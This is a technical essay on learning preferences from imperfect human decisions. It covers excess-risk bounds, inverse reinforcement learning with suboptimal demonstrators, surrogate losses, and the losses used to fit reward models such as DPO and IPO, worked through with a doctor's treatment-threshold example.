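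The range can also be wide in relative terms when thresholds are low, as they often are in medicine. In the Cleveland Clinic study of blood clots, the treatment decisions implied a threshold of 0.55% and the survey answers implied one of 5%. If c were 5%, each needless treatment would add at most 0.05 to the excess risk. Since 48% of patients were treated, needless treatment would add less than 0.024 per patient on average. Unless the doctors also left many high-risk patients untreated, a Δ of 0.024 would be compatible with both thresholds.

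### Records without a clean threshold

The observer can apply the same test to any record by calculating the excess risk that each candidate value of c would imply. A treated patient adds c − q if c is above q, and an untreated patient adds q − c if c is below q. The observer keeps the values of c for which the average excess risk over all patients is at most Δ. These values form an interval because the average is a convex function of c.

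Errors visible in the record narrow this range. Suppose q is spread evenly and the doctor with c = 0.1 makes the wrong choice for a random 5% of patients. With Δ = 0.025, a long record gives a range of about 0.04 to 0.24. If the doctor switched cleanly at 0.1, the range would be 0 to 0.32 for the same Δ. The random errors add about 0.02 to the excess risk, which is most of the 0.025 allowed, so less is left for hidden errors.

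If this doctor saw only obvious cases, and heart attacks and healthy patients were equally common, her slips would give her an excess risk of 0.025 per patient whatever her c. The observer would therefore learn nothing about c, whereas the noise model gives a confident but arbitrary estimate of 0.5. Unequal error rates are more informative. The noisy doctor who misses 6% of obvious heart attacks and treats 23% of healthy patients has an excess risk of 0.03 + 0.085c, so with Δ = 0.06 her c can be at most 0.35. The noise model gives exactly 0.3 for the same record, but it requires an assumption about how error rates depend on the stakes.

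In the example of the doctor who ignores the ECG, the observer can correct some of her decisions without knowing the cause of her errors. If half her patients have mild symptoms and her c is 0.2, her excess risk is 0.079. An observer who allows Δ = 0.08 will conclude that c is at most about 0.2. Patients with mild symptoms and an abnormal ECG have q = 0.55, which is above every remaining candidate value of c, so the observer can tell her that she should treat them. About 83 of every 1,000 patients are in this group, and 46 of them are having a heart attack. The observer cannot tell whether she should treat the patients with a normal ECG, because some candidate values are below their risk and others are above it.

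If a doctor consistently applies a threshold t, however, the observer can never be sure that any of her decisions is wrong, because c = t always remains possible and would make her rule optimal. Without further evidence, a bound on excess risk lets a system improve on a person only where the person's decisions conflict with each other.

### Learning from less skilled experts

The feasible reward set is the counterpart, in a sequential task, of a range for c. It contains every reward function consistent with the behaviour under the assumed model. The set is large even when the demonstrator is flawless, because seeing the best action shows that the alternatives are no better, but not how much worse they are.

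In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) show that less skilled people can supply some of this missing information. Their example is a racing team that has data on professionals, test drivers and young talents. They assume that one expert is optimal and that each other expert's expected total reward, starting from any state, is at most some number ξ below the optimal expert's. The observer knows ξ for each of these other experts. This bound is stricter than one on average excess risk, because it must hold in every state.

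Suppose a flawless consultant treats a patient at q = 0.3, which shows that c is at most 0.3. A junior doctor with the same values sends home another patient at q = 0.3. If the observer knows that each of the junior's decisions has an expected loss within 0.05 of the minimum, then q − c is at most 0.05, so c is at least 0.25. The junior's mistake narrows the range for c from 0–0.3 to 0.25–0.3 because the observer knows a limit on how bad it was.

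In the general case, let ζ(s, a) be the amount by which action a is worse than the best action in state s. If a less skilled expert takes this action with probability π(a|s), then

ζ(s, a) ≤ ξ / (d(s) × π(a|s)),

where d(s) is the number of times the expert can expect to visit s, giving less weight to later visits. The expert pays the cost ζ every time, so an action that the expert takes often without falling far behind cannot be very bad. With ξ = 0.5 and d(s) = 1, an action that the expert always takes can be at most 0.5 worse than the best one. If the expert takes it one time in ten, it could be 5 worse.

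A less skilled expert excludes no further reward functions if they behave exactly like the optimal expert, or if the bound is too loose. Poiani and colleagues limit the reward at each step to between 0 and 1 and discount later rewards by a factor γ per step, so the total discounted rewards of two experts can't differ by more than 1/(1 − γ). When γ = 0.9, a bound of 10 or more excludes no reward function. In the junior doctor example, a bound of 0.3 or more excludes nothing, because c is above 0 anyway.

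Poiani and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, estimating the feasible set with the additional experts takes at least as much data as with the optimal expert alone. It can take much more if the additional experts vary their actions a lot, because the observer has to estimate how often they take each one.

### When nobody is optimal

The observer may not need an optimal expert to estimate c. Suppose that q is spread evenly and two doctors with the same c switch at 0.1 and 0.25, each with an excess risk of at most 0.005. The first doctor's record implies that c is between 0 and 0.2, and the second's implies that it is between 0.15 and 0.35. So c must be between 0.15 and 0.2, and neither doctor's threshold is optimal. A hundred more doctors who switched at 0.1 would not narrow this range. If the doctors had different values of c, the range could be wrong for all of them.

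Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, apply the same idea to sequential tasks. For each demonstrator k, the observer has a bound ε_k and requires that

(highest achievable reward) − (demonstrator k's reward) ≤ ε_k,

where both terms are averages over starting states and time, with later steps discounted. The observer keeps the reward functions that meet this condition for every demonstrator. When the numbers of states and actions are finite, the conditions are linear, so standard optimisation software can handle them. To fix the scale, Kim and colleagues require the rewards of all state-action pairs to be non-negative and add up to one.

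Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the feasible set. Kim and colleagues prove that it strictly shrinks if

ε′ < α / N,

where ε′ is the new demonstrator's bound, N is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators used, and α is the share of time that the new one spends on other pairs. The condition becomes clearer if we consider a reward function that pays 1/N for each pair already used and nothing for the rest. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under it, so their behaviour cannot exclude it. The new demonstrator earns only (1 − α)/N and falls short by α/N, which excludes it if the bound is lower than that. For example, if the others used 50 pairs and the new demonstrator spends 40% of the time elsewhere, the bound must be below 0.008. That is less strict than it looks, since nobody can earn more than 0.02 under this reward function.

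The feasible set may still contain seriously wrong reward functions after it shrinks. One of Kim and colleagues' guarantees applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. Another requires only that the demonstrators cover enough of the possible mistakes. For each wrong reward function under which the truly best behaviour would fall short by more than δ, some demonstrator k must satisfy two conditions. First, their bound ε_k must be nearly tight, meaning that they fall short of the best behaviour by at least ε_k − δ under some correct reward function. Second, their gap behind that behaviour must be wider under the wrong function. They then fall short of the wrong function's optimum by more than δ + (ε_k − δ) = ε_k, which breaks their bound and excludes the function. A demonstrator with a very loose bound cannot exclude a function this way, however unusual their behaviour.

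Demonstrations can never rule out every uninformative reward function, because everyone is optimal if every action earns the same reward. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the feasible reward function that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline known to be much worse, such as acting at random. This problem doesn't arise in the doctor's case, because we have already assumed that the right decision has a lower loss than the wrong one.

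They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that move a traveller to another square. The simulated demonstrators ignored any portal they did not know about, which is a systematic error. In one test, each demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew one different portal. The table shows how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short of optimal under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps. Lower values are better.

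| What demonstrators knew | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more portal each time | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One more portal each time | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One different portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One different portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the second test, 19 of the 20 demonstrators walked past any given portal. A maximum-entropy method tends to assign high rewards to whatever people do most often, so it learned the majority's mistake. The feasible-set method does not depend on how many demonstrators make each choice. But Kim and colleagues fixed the rationality parameter at 1 for every demonstrator, and a noise model with better-chosen values might have done better.

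A second experiment used a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to calculator tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made dummy calls for the others. With all five, the feasible-set method ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time, up from 64% with one demonstrator. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than guessing. Both experiments used artificial demonstrators, so they do not show whether real people's errors differ enough from one another for the method to work.

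### Errors that persist and errors that fade

If a person's errors persist, an observer who overestimates the person's skill cannot count on more demonstrations to correct the result. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task, for example by changing the friction of the objects a robot handles. They assume that the expert follows the causal-entropy model with a known level of noise. Under this assumption, the worst-case loss from using the inferred reward falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations.

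If the assumption is wrong, for example because the expert is noisier than expected, the guarantee includes an additional error term proportional to the expert's suboptimality. This term remains even with more demonstrations from the same expert, because they do not make the expert better. The term is an upper bound, so some kinds of error may do less harm. The simulated experts in the paper's main experiments fit the assumed model exactly, so they provide no evidence of how large the additional error would be in practice.

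Choosing more informative situations can still reduce the rest of the error, just as borderline patients reveal more about c than obvious ones. In a test with 100 random mazes, a version of the method that always picked the most informative maze did as well with 20 demonstrations as a version that went through the mazes in turn did with 100.

The outlook is better if the person is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of someone discovering which films they like while a recommendation system tries to infer their taste. One of its two models is the no-regret learner, who over T decisions loses at most f(T) in total compared with the best fixed way of acting. The learner's average excess risk is therefore at most Δ = f(T)/T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows.

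Suppose a doctor's total excess risk after T decisions is at most √T. Then Δ is 0.01 after 10,000 decisions and 0.001 after a million. If q is spread evenly, the range for c shrinks from at most ±0.14 to at most ±0.045. More data narrows the range here because the doctor improves, but halving the range takes 16 times as many decisions.

For tasks in general, the paper proves that an observer can do almost as well as a no-regret learner by assuming that the best action in each state is the one the learner took there last time. The observer's total loss is then at most f(T) plus the number of states, if a single wrong choice adds at most 1 to the loss. The observer is imitating the learner with a short delay and does not correct the learner's remaining mistakes. An observer generally cannot tell from such a learner how large the rewards are. The doctor's case is easier because q varies from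 patient to patient, and knowing the best decision at every level of risk is enough to find c.

In the paper's other model, the learner's estimates converge on the true rewards and the choices follow the Boltzmann formula. An observer who knows β and the sum of the rewards can then work out the size of each reward from how often the learner takes each action.

### Where the bound could come from

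None of these methods gives the observer a way to find the bound. The doctor's record is not enough, because her excess risk depends on c, which the observer is trying to infer. A record can show that Δ is too small. For the doctor who ignores the ECG, no value of c fits her record if Δ is below 0.042. But her true excess risk is 0.079, and the record does not rule out a higher figure.

When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the method's performance and whether the demonstrators still satisfy them. This can fail badly with systematic errors. The doctor who halves every probability applies a consistent threshold, so an observer could tighten Δ to zero without finding a contradiction, and would then conclude that she chooses optimally with c = 0.2. Checking performance would reveal the mistake only if the observer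 had separate evidence of what she values. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is only a heuristic and that better methods are needed.

A bound on excess risk could come from a test in which researchers set the values themselves. Participants in Knox and colleagues' delivery task knew what every outcome was worth, so researchers could calculate how far someone's driving fell short of the best. A simulated emergency room with a stated value for each outcome could provide a similar figure for doctors. To apply that figure to real work, the observer would have to assume that doctors are about as careful with real patients and that the mix of cases is similar.

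Performance records could also help to bound excess risk. A racing team knows how much slower its test drivers are than its professionals, but it can use lap times to bound the difference in reward only if it also knows how much lap time matters compared with safety or wear on the car. Theorists can often prove a bound on excess risk for a learning algorithm because they know the loss and the procedure that minimises it, but they have no such proof for a doctor's training.

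## People as minimising a substitute loss

In this model, the doctor chooses her rule by minimising a surrogate loss, an easier substitute for the loss she cares about. In the noise and restricted-choice models, she aims at that loss itself, though she may slip or overlook evidence.

### Answering an easier question

Psychologists have studied a similar habit in judgement, which *Representativeness Revisited* (Kahneman and Frederick, 2002) calls attribute substitution. A person faced with a difficult question answers an easier one instead. Kahneman's 2002 Nobel lecture gives the example of someone who is asked what share of long-distance relationships break up within a year and answers according to how easily such break-ups come to mind.

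In one experiment he describes, people read a sketch of a student called Tom W. One group ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group, all graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The average rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. But the second group should have given more weight to the sizes of the fields than to the resemblance, because the researchers had written the sketch to fit fields with few students and had given that group reasons to distrust it.

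According to Kahneman, people usually understand the question but don't notice that they are answering a different one. An observer who asks a doctor what she is aiming at may therefore not learn about her substitute loss.

Laidlaw and Russell consider surrogate losses for a different reason, which comes from optimisation. Suppose the doctor gives each patient a score f and treats those for whom f is at least 0. A small change in how she scores patients usually changes none of her decisions, so the true loss stays the same and she can't use it to tell which way to adjust. When a patient's score crosses 0, the loss jumps. A surrogate changes gradually with the scores, so she can use it to choose a direction. Learning algorithms use surrogates for this reason, but that is not evidence that people do.

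### The weighted surrogate

The surrogate replaces the fixed charges in the true loss with a function V of the patient's score, weighted by c or 1 − c:

c × V(f) for a healthy patient,

(1 − c) × V(−f) for a sick patient.

V rises as its argument passes through 0, so the loss increases with the score for a healthy patient and decreases with it for a sick one. The weights c and 1 − c are the doctor's own.

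If she can choose any score for each patient, she will pick the one that minimises the expected surrogate loss, given the patient's risk q. The table shows this score for three common choices of V.

| Surrogate | V(f) | Best score at risk q | Best score if c = 0.1 and q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 + f) | 1 if q > c, −1 if q < c | 1 |
| Squared | (1 + f)² | (q − c)/(q + c − 2qc) | 0.59 |
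| Logistic | log(1 + e^f) | logit(q) − logit(c) | 1.35 |

The scores differ, but all three are positive when q is above c and negative when q is below c, so the surrogates lead to the same decisions as the true loss.

### Why a flawless doctor loses nothing

Laidlaw and Russell prove this for a family of surrogates in Lemma F.1. If V is convex (its slope never falls as f rises) and strictly increasing near 0, and every score function is available, then minimising the surrogate gives an optimal rule for the true loss.

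To see why, take a patient with risk q. At score f, the expected surrogate loss is

c(1 − q)V(f) + (1 − c)q V(−f).

The two weights are the expected true losses from treating and from not treating, and the second exceeds the first by q − c. The slope of this expression at f = 0 is therefore −(q − c) times the slope of V at 0. If q is above c, the expression is falling at 0, so a slightly positive score is better than 0. Because the expression is convex, every negative score is worse than 0. The best score is therefore positive, and the doctor treats. If q is below c, the same argument with the signs reversed shows that she does not treat. Since every score function is available, she can choose the best score for each patient without affecting the scores of other patients.

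This argument assumes that V has a single slope at 0, a condition the lemma leaves out. Laidlaw and Russell adapted their proof from Rosasco, De Vito and colleagues (2003), whose paper *Are Loss Functions All the Same?* does mention the condition. Suppose V has a kink at 0, with a slope of 1 just below it and 3 just above. A doctor with c = 0.1 will then give a score of 0 to everyone whose risk is between 1/28 and 1/4, because moving the score either way raises the expected loss. If she treats patients who score 0, her threshold is 1/28, and an observer will conclude that she considers a missed heart attack 27 times as bad as a needless treatment, when the true figure is 9. The three surrogates in the table have no kink at 0, so they avoid this problem.

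With that condition added, an observer can recover c in the same way, and from the same number of decisions, as if the doctor minimised the true loss. The observer doesn't need to know which surrogate she uses, and couldn't find out from her decisions. This is why Laidlaw and Russell do not treat surrogate losses as a separate model of error.

They say that their results for doctors who choose from a limited set of rules do not hold after the change of loss, whether or not the observer knows the set, because different losses may lead to different rules when the set is limited. But they claim that obvious cases remain uninformative about c for any doctor, limited or not. They argue that without uncertainty the doctor's rule will have zero loss, and so must be optimal.

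### When the scores are limited too

An example shows how a surrogate can mislead a doctor with limited rules, and why the argument about obvious cases needs a further condition. Suppose a blood test gives a reading x. Of the patients who arrive, 40% are healthy and have x = 0, 40% are having a heart attack and have x = 1, and 20% are having a heart attack and have x = 10. The doctor has c = 0.5 and scores each patient as x − b, so she can choose only the cutoff b. She would make no errors with any b above 0 and up to 1.

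With squared loss, she chooses b to minimise

½ × [0.4(1 − b)² + 0.4b² + 0.2(9 − b)²],

where the three terms come from the patients at x = 0, 1 and 10. The derivative is b − 2.2, so the best cutoff is 2.2. She sends home everyone at x = 1 and misses two thirds of the heart attacks.

This happens because squared loss penalises a sick patient's score for being above 1 as well as below it. At b = 0.5, the patients at x = 10 score 9.5 and account for almost all of the surrogate loss. Raising the cutoff to 2.2 reduces the surrogate loss from 7.3 to 5.9 but increases the true loss from 0 to 0.2. With logistic loss, which never penalises a sick patient's high score, she would have chosen a cutoff of about 0.5 and made no errors.

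Her values also move the cutoff in the wrong direction. For a general c, the cutoff that minimises the surrogate is (1.8 − 1.4c)/(0.6 − 0.2c), which is 2.86 when c = 0.1 and 1.29 when c = 0.9. The more she worries about missing heart attacks, the higher the reading she requires before treating, because the patients at x = 10 then count for more in the surrogate.

No value of c explains her record under the true loss, because she declines to treat patients who are certainly having a heart attack. An observer using the Boltzmann formula would estimate c at close to 1, as if she hardly minded missing heart attacks, when she actually considers the two errors equally bad.

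Every patient in this example is an obvious case, yet the doctor makes mistakes. Laidlaw and Russell's argument fails here because it requires the surrogate loss to reach zero. No cutoff achieves that, although several bring the true loss to zero. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) calls a problem realizable if some rule in the class is right about every case. This example is realizable, so realizability isn't enough for the argument to hold.

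Rescaling the scores can help. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) explains that the usual guarantees for surrogates assume every function is available, but that researchers have designed surrogates with a guarantee for realizable problems when the available scores can be scaled up or down. If our doctor used hinge loss and could double her scores, a cutoff of 0.5 would give scores of −1, 1 and 19, so the hinge loss would be zero and the argument about obvious cases would hold.

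With squared loss, a doctor who can choose both the scale and the cutoff treats everyone if her c is below about 0.44, exactly the sick patients if it is between 0.44 and 0.51, and only those at x = 10 if it is higher. Her values affect which mistakes she makes, so an observer who knew her surrogate loss and her limits could learn something about c from obvious cases alone.

Surrogates other than squared loss can also go badly wrong. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) proves that, when scores are weighted sums of the evidence, for any non-negative surrogate of this general kind there is a problem in which minimising it gives weights almost unrelated to the right ones. This happens even though the best possible rule for that problem is itself a weighted sum.

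### A wrong answer that looks right

The contradiction in the blood-test record at least warns the observer that something is wrong. With uncertain patients, there may be no warning. Suppose that q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the doctor knows every patient's risk exactly. She scores patients as q − b and chooses b by minimising squared loss. Her cutoff is then

b = (5c − 1)/3.

A doctor with c = 0.3 treats everyone whose risk is at least 1/6. Her decisions switch exactly at that cutoff, so the observer will conclude that she considers a missed heart attack five times as bad as a needless treatment, when she actually considers it a little more than twice as bad. The doctor with c = 0.1 has a negative cutoff, so she treats everyone.

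The distortion arises only when the surrogate loss is combined with the limit on scores. Under the true loss she would choose b = c, the flawless rule, even with limited scores, and squared loss would lead her to the same rule if the scores were unlimited.

An observer who knows that she uses squared loss and this kind of score can undo the distortion by computing c = (3b + 1)/5, as long as her cutoff falls between 0 and 1. But the correction depends on the surrogate. With hinge loss and the same scores, the doctor with c = 0.3 would treat everyone, and the observer could not distinguish her from a doctor with c = 0.1. An observer who assumed only that her excess risk was at most 0.01 would place c between about 0.03 and 0.31, a range that includes the true value, and so would do better than one who guessed the wrong surrogate.

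### Evidence from trainee diagnosticians

Gluck and Bower (1988), in *From Conditioning to Category Learning*, tested a model of people that combines squared loss with limited scores. In their model, each symptom has a weight, the score is the sum of the weights of the symptoms present, and people learn the weights that minimise the squared error of their predictions. The same rule describes many results on how animals learn to associate a signal with food or a shock.

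Nineteen students each diagnosed 250 invented patients, who had some of four symptoms and either a rare disease (a quarter of patients) or a common one. After each diagnosis, the students were told the right answer. One symptom was typical of the rare disease, but because that disease was rare, only half the patients with the symptom had the disease. The model still gives this symptom a positive weight towards the rare disease, because patients who had the symptom and the common disease tended to have other symptoms too. When Gluck and Bower asked what share of patients with the symptom had the rare disease, the students answered 67% on average, an error in the direction the model predicts.

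The students' diagnoses of complete charts fit the model less well. Over the last 50 patients, the share of students who chose the rare disease for each combination of symptoms was close to the true probability of that disease, with an average gap of 3 percentage points. The average gap from the model's predictions was 7 points. A preference learner usually has only such decisions to go on, and here they showed little sign of the substitute. (They were not flawless either, since a flawless diagnostician would always choose the likelier disease.)

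Among patients who had that symptom and no other, 67% did have the rare disease. The students may therefore have answered 67% because they were answering a question about those patients instead, which would be attribute substitution rather than squared loss.

### Substitutes that do not count errors

The surrogate in Lemma F.1 is close to the true loss. It still penalises treating healthy patients and missing sick ones, using the doctor's own weights and the true risks. Many of the substitutions Kahneman describes instead replace the quantity a person is supposed to judge.

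Suppose that a doctor with c = 0.5 judges the risk of a heart attack by how closely the patient resembles a typical heart-attack patient, and ignores how rare heart attacks are. In effect, she assumes that half her patients are having one, when the true share is 10%. This multiplies the odds she perceives by nine, so she treats everyone whose true risk is at least 0.1. Her decisions are identical to those of a flawless doctor with c = 0.1, and Lemma F.1 does not protect the observer here, even if the doctor can use any rule.

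Substitution can also distort what people say about their values. Kahneman reports a study in which separate groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. He suggests that people respond to the image of a single bird and neglect the number. An observer who took the answers at face value would conclude that people in the first group value a bird at 4 cents and people in the last group value it at less than 0.05 cents.

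No choice of V can represent these errors, but an observer can sometimes detect them by changing the situation. If the doctor who judges by resemblance moved to a ward where 30% of patients were having heart attacks, her threshold would rise from 0.1 to 0.3. A flawless doctor's threshold would stay at her c.

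## Surrogate losses used to fit reward models

AI developers also minimise a substitute loss when they fit a reward model to people's comparisons. They want the model to rank each pair of responses as people do, but a count of misranked pairs is as hard to minimise as the doctor's true loss, and for the same reason. They therefore minimise a smoother loss, most often the logistic loss. If a person preferred response A to response B, this loss is

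log(1 + e^(−z)), where z = r(A) − r(B)

is the gap between the two rewards.

### Two readings of one formula

The logistic loss is −log σ(z), where z is A's reward minus B's and σ(z) is the probability of choosing A in the Bradley-Terry model. If people choose as that model describes, minimising the loss finds the reward function that makes their comparisons most probable. On this reading, the formula describes how people choose, and the size of each reward gap shows how reliably they pick the better response.

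Under the second reading, which involves no such claim, the developer only wants a score that puts each pair in the order most people would, so only the sign of z matters. The developer uses the logistic loss to find such a score.

The doctor with c = 0.1 who makes the wrong choice for a random 5% of patients shows the difference. Suppose q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and z is the gap in value between treating and sending home. If z can take any value at each level of risk, minimizing the logistic loss gives z = logit(0.95) = 2.94 wherever q is above 0.1 and −2.94 below. These values misrepresent the stakes, since they make treatment as valuable at q = 0.11 as at q = 1. But the sign changes at exactly 0.1, so the observer recovers c. An observer who takes the Boltzmann formula literally must set z = β(q − c). The best fit then puts c at about 0.03, as if the doctor considered a missed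 heart attack almost 30 times as bad as a needless treatment, when the true figure is 9.

### Why the logistic loss finds the majority's choice

Let p be the share of people who prefer A to B. The expected logistic loss for this pair is

p log(1 + e^(−z)) + (1 − p) log(1 + e^z),

which is smallest at z = logit(p). This is positive when p is above ½ and negative when p is below it, so the better score goes to the response that the majority prefers, whatever process produced p.

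Statisticians call this property Fisher consistency, meaning that minimising the surrogate over all possible functions also minimises the target loss. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) credit Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) with the foundational account of which convex losses are Fisher consistent. Such a loss must be differentiable at z = 0 with a negative derivative, a requirement similar to the condition missing from Laidlaw and Russell's lemma about doctors.

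Training never reaches the exact minimum, so developers also need to know how much a near miss can cost. A calibration inequality answers that. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, apply the standard one for logistic loss to preference learning:

lost agreement ≤ √2 × √(excess logistic risk).

Agreement is the share of comparisons in which the model ranks the preferred response higher, with half credit for ties. Lost agreement is the gap between this share and the highest share any function could reach. An excess risk of 0.005 allows lost agreement of up to 0.1, or ten percentage points.

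The proof starts with one pair. If the model predicts that a share p̂ will prefer A, its excess logistic risk is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p and p̂. By Pinsker's inequality, |p − p̂| is at most the square root of half that divergence. If the model ranks the pair wrongly, p and p̂ lie on opposite sides of ½, so the lost agreement, |2p − 1|, is at most 2|p − p̂|. Combining these inequalities gives the bound for one pair, and averaging over pairs preserves it because the square root is concave.

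How close the true loss comes to this limit depends on how divided people are. If every pair splits people 55 to 45, a model that very slightly favors the less popular option in each pair has an excess risk of only about 0.005. It agrees with 45% of labels when 55% was possible, so its true loss is the full 0.1 above the minimum. If every pair splits people 90 to 10, a model with the same excess risk can misrank at most about 1.4% of pairs, which raises its true loss by 0.011.

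Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the logistic loss without a separate reward model. It trains the language model itself and treats

r(y) = τ log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

as the reward of response y, where π(y) is the probability that the model now gives y, π_ref(y) is the probability that a fixed reference model gives it, and τ is a positive constant. A model therefore agrees with a label if it has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 1% and the other 4%, and training changes these to 0.5% and 1%. This counts as agreement, although both responses have become rarer and the worse one is still more common. Wills and colleagues accordingly do not treat agreement as a full measure of the quality of what a model writes.

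### Other losses

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) surveys methods that keep the same gap z but change the loss. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a squared loss, and SLiC-HF uses a hinge loss. The table shows which gap minimises each loss on average when a share p of people prefer A and the model can choose any gap. It also includes a loss from inverse optimisation, the branch of operations research that infers an objective from observed decisions.

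| Loss | Formula | Best gap if p = 0.6 | If p = 0.95 | If p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 0.41 | 2.94 | No limit |
| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Hinge (SLiC-HF) | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |
| Suboptimality | max(0, −z) | 0 | 0 | 0 or more |

The first three losses all recover the majority's choice, but their gaps mean different things. With logistic loss, the gap is the log-odds of people's choices. With squared loss, it is 2p − 1, the margin of the vote. With hinge loss, it indicates only which response the majority prefers. When everyone prefers A, the logistic loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps widening it. Raheja and Pochhi describe IPO as a remedy for this kind of overfitting, because the squared loss stops rewarding a wider gap at z = 1. Above 1, it penalises a correct ranking for having too wide a gap,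 the same property that misled the doctor with the blood test.

The suboptimality loss is the highest available reward minus the reward of the observed decision, which is how much the person gave up if the candidate reward function is right. For a pair of responses, it is zero whenever the chosen response scores at least as high as the other. A reward function that gives everything the same score therefore has zero loss, and if people disagree about a pair, a tie minimizes the loss. The loss needs a fixed reward scale to be useful. The hinge loss avoids this problem by requiring the chosen response to score at least 1 higher than the other.

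The doctor's c already has a fixed scale. The suboptimality loss of a decision is the amount it adds to the doctor's excess risk under a candidate c. An observer with a bound on excess risk keeps every c for which the average loss satisfies the bound, whereas inverse optimisation picks the c with the lowest average loss. At that c, the number of treated patients with risk below c equals the number of untreated patients with risk above c.

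For the slipping doctor, this gives an estimate of 0.14 instead of 0.1. Most patients are above the threshold, so most slips are failures to treat, and failing to treat a patient at q = 0.9 looks like a large error unless c is high. Noise that ignores the stakes therefore biases this estimate upwards, but much less than it biases the Boltzmann formula, which gives 0.5 from obvious cases.

### When the model cannot score every pair freely

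The guarantee of recovering the majority's choice assumes that each pair's gap can change independently of the others. The next table shows the slipping doctor's threshold when the score must instead be a straight line in q.

| Loss | Free score at each q | Straight-line score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Squared | 0.1 | Treats everyone |
| Hinge | 0.1 | Treats everyone |
| Suboptimality | Ties everywhere | 0.14 (slope fixed at 1) |

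A straight line with its threshold at 0.1 would match the doctor's decisions as often as any rule could, but fitting a line by minimizing any of these losses gives a different threshold.

Mohri and Zhong warn more generally that a model can have nearly the lowest surrogate loss in its class and still rank responses badly. Suppose the class contains a model that scores everything equally, and no model in the class can separate the scores of some pair of near-identical responses by more than ε. Suppose also that every comparison is between these two responses and everyone prefers the same one. With ε = 0.01, the best model's logistic loss is only 0.005 below that of the model that scores everything equally. Yet the best model gets every comparison right, while the other gets them all wrong if ties count as errors. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, no useful bound can connect excess logistic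 loss to excess ranking error.

This is consistent with the bound in Wills and colleagues, which would allow a loss of only 0.1 for an excess of 0.005. They measure excess risk relative to the best of all functions, while Mohri and Zhong measure it relative to the best model in the class. An unrestricted function could bring the loss on this pair down to zero, so by the first measure the uninformative model has an excess of 0.69, and at that excess the bound allows any loss. A developer can compare a model with others in its class but usually doesn't know the lowest possible loss, so the excess they can measure is usually the one that gives the weaker guarantee.

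The example is a worst case, and its assumptions may not suit language models. If a developer can multiply a model's scores by any number, the gap between any two responses with different scores can grow without limit. Mohri and Zhong describe language models as having such unbounded scores. They also prove that scaling up the scores restores consistency when there are finitely many pairs, the labels never conflict and some model ranks every pair correctly. However, fine-tuning that changes only a small part of a model limits the gaps in practice.

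Their remedy is to require a margin γ by replacing z with z − γ in the loss. With logistic loss and γ = 4, every misranked pair has a loss of at least log(1 + e⁴) = 4.02, so an average loss of 0.4 would mean that at most 10% of pairs are misranked. The bound is weak when the model cannot reach the margin. If the model's gaps never exceed 2, its average loss is at least 2.13 even when it ranks every pair correctly, so the bound can guarantee only that no more than 53% are misranked. The same calculation gives 60% for a hinge loss, 36% for a squared hinge and 22% for a cubed hinge.

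Mohri and Zhong conclude that losses that rise steeply for bad errors give better guarantees for models of limited capacity. But this ranking holds only for margins larger than the model can achieve. With no margin, the logistic bound for the same model could fall to 18%. They also group IPO with the squared hinge, although their theorems assume a loss that never rises as z grows, and IPO's loss does rise.

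Requiring the same margin for every pair of responses forces a model to separate near-synonyms as much as responses with very different meanings. Mohri and Zhong therefore scale the margin by how different the two responses are. They report that this version of DPO won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons of generated text, a modest improvement.

### When no reward function fits

A larger model can come closer to any given score function, but a reward function still gives each response only one number. The gaps around any three responses must therefore add up to zero:

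[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0.

People's choices need not obey this. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. Each log-odds is log 2, so they add up to 3 log 2, or 2.08. Such a cycle can arise even if each person is consistent, because people can have different rankings. By symmetry, minimizing the logistic loss gives all three responses the same reward.

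Wills and colleagues square this sum, average it over random triples of responses and call the result the triangle-curl. It is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds. They show that even an unlimited reward model may have an excess logistic risk of up to 1/24 of the triangle-curl. In the example, that limit is 0.040 and the actual excess is 0.038, which more data or computing power would not reduce.

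Dong and colleagues split the excess loss into one part from responses that the model cannot distinguish and another from preferences that no reward function can fit. A richer representation of the responses reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it reveals more cycles in the preferences. In their experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. If the richer representation contains everything in the simpler one, a reward function could ignore the additional detail, so the higher loss at larger sizes must have a cause besides cycles, such as limited data.

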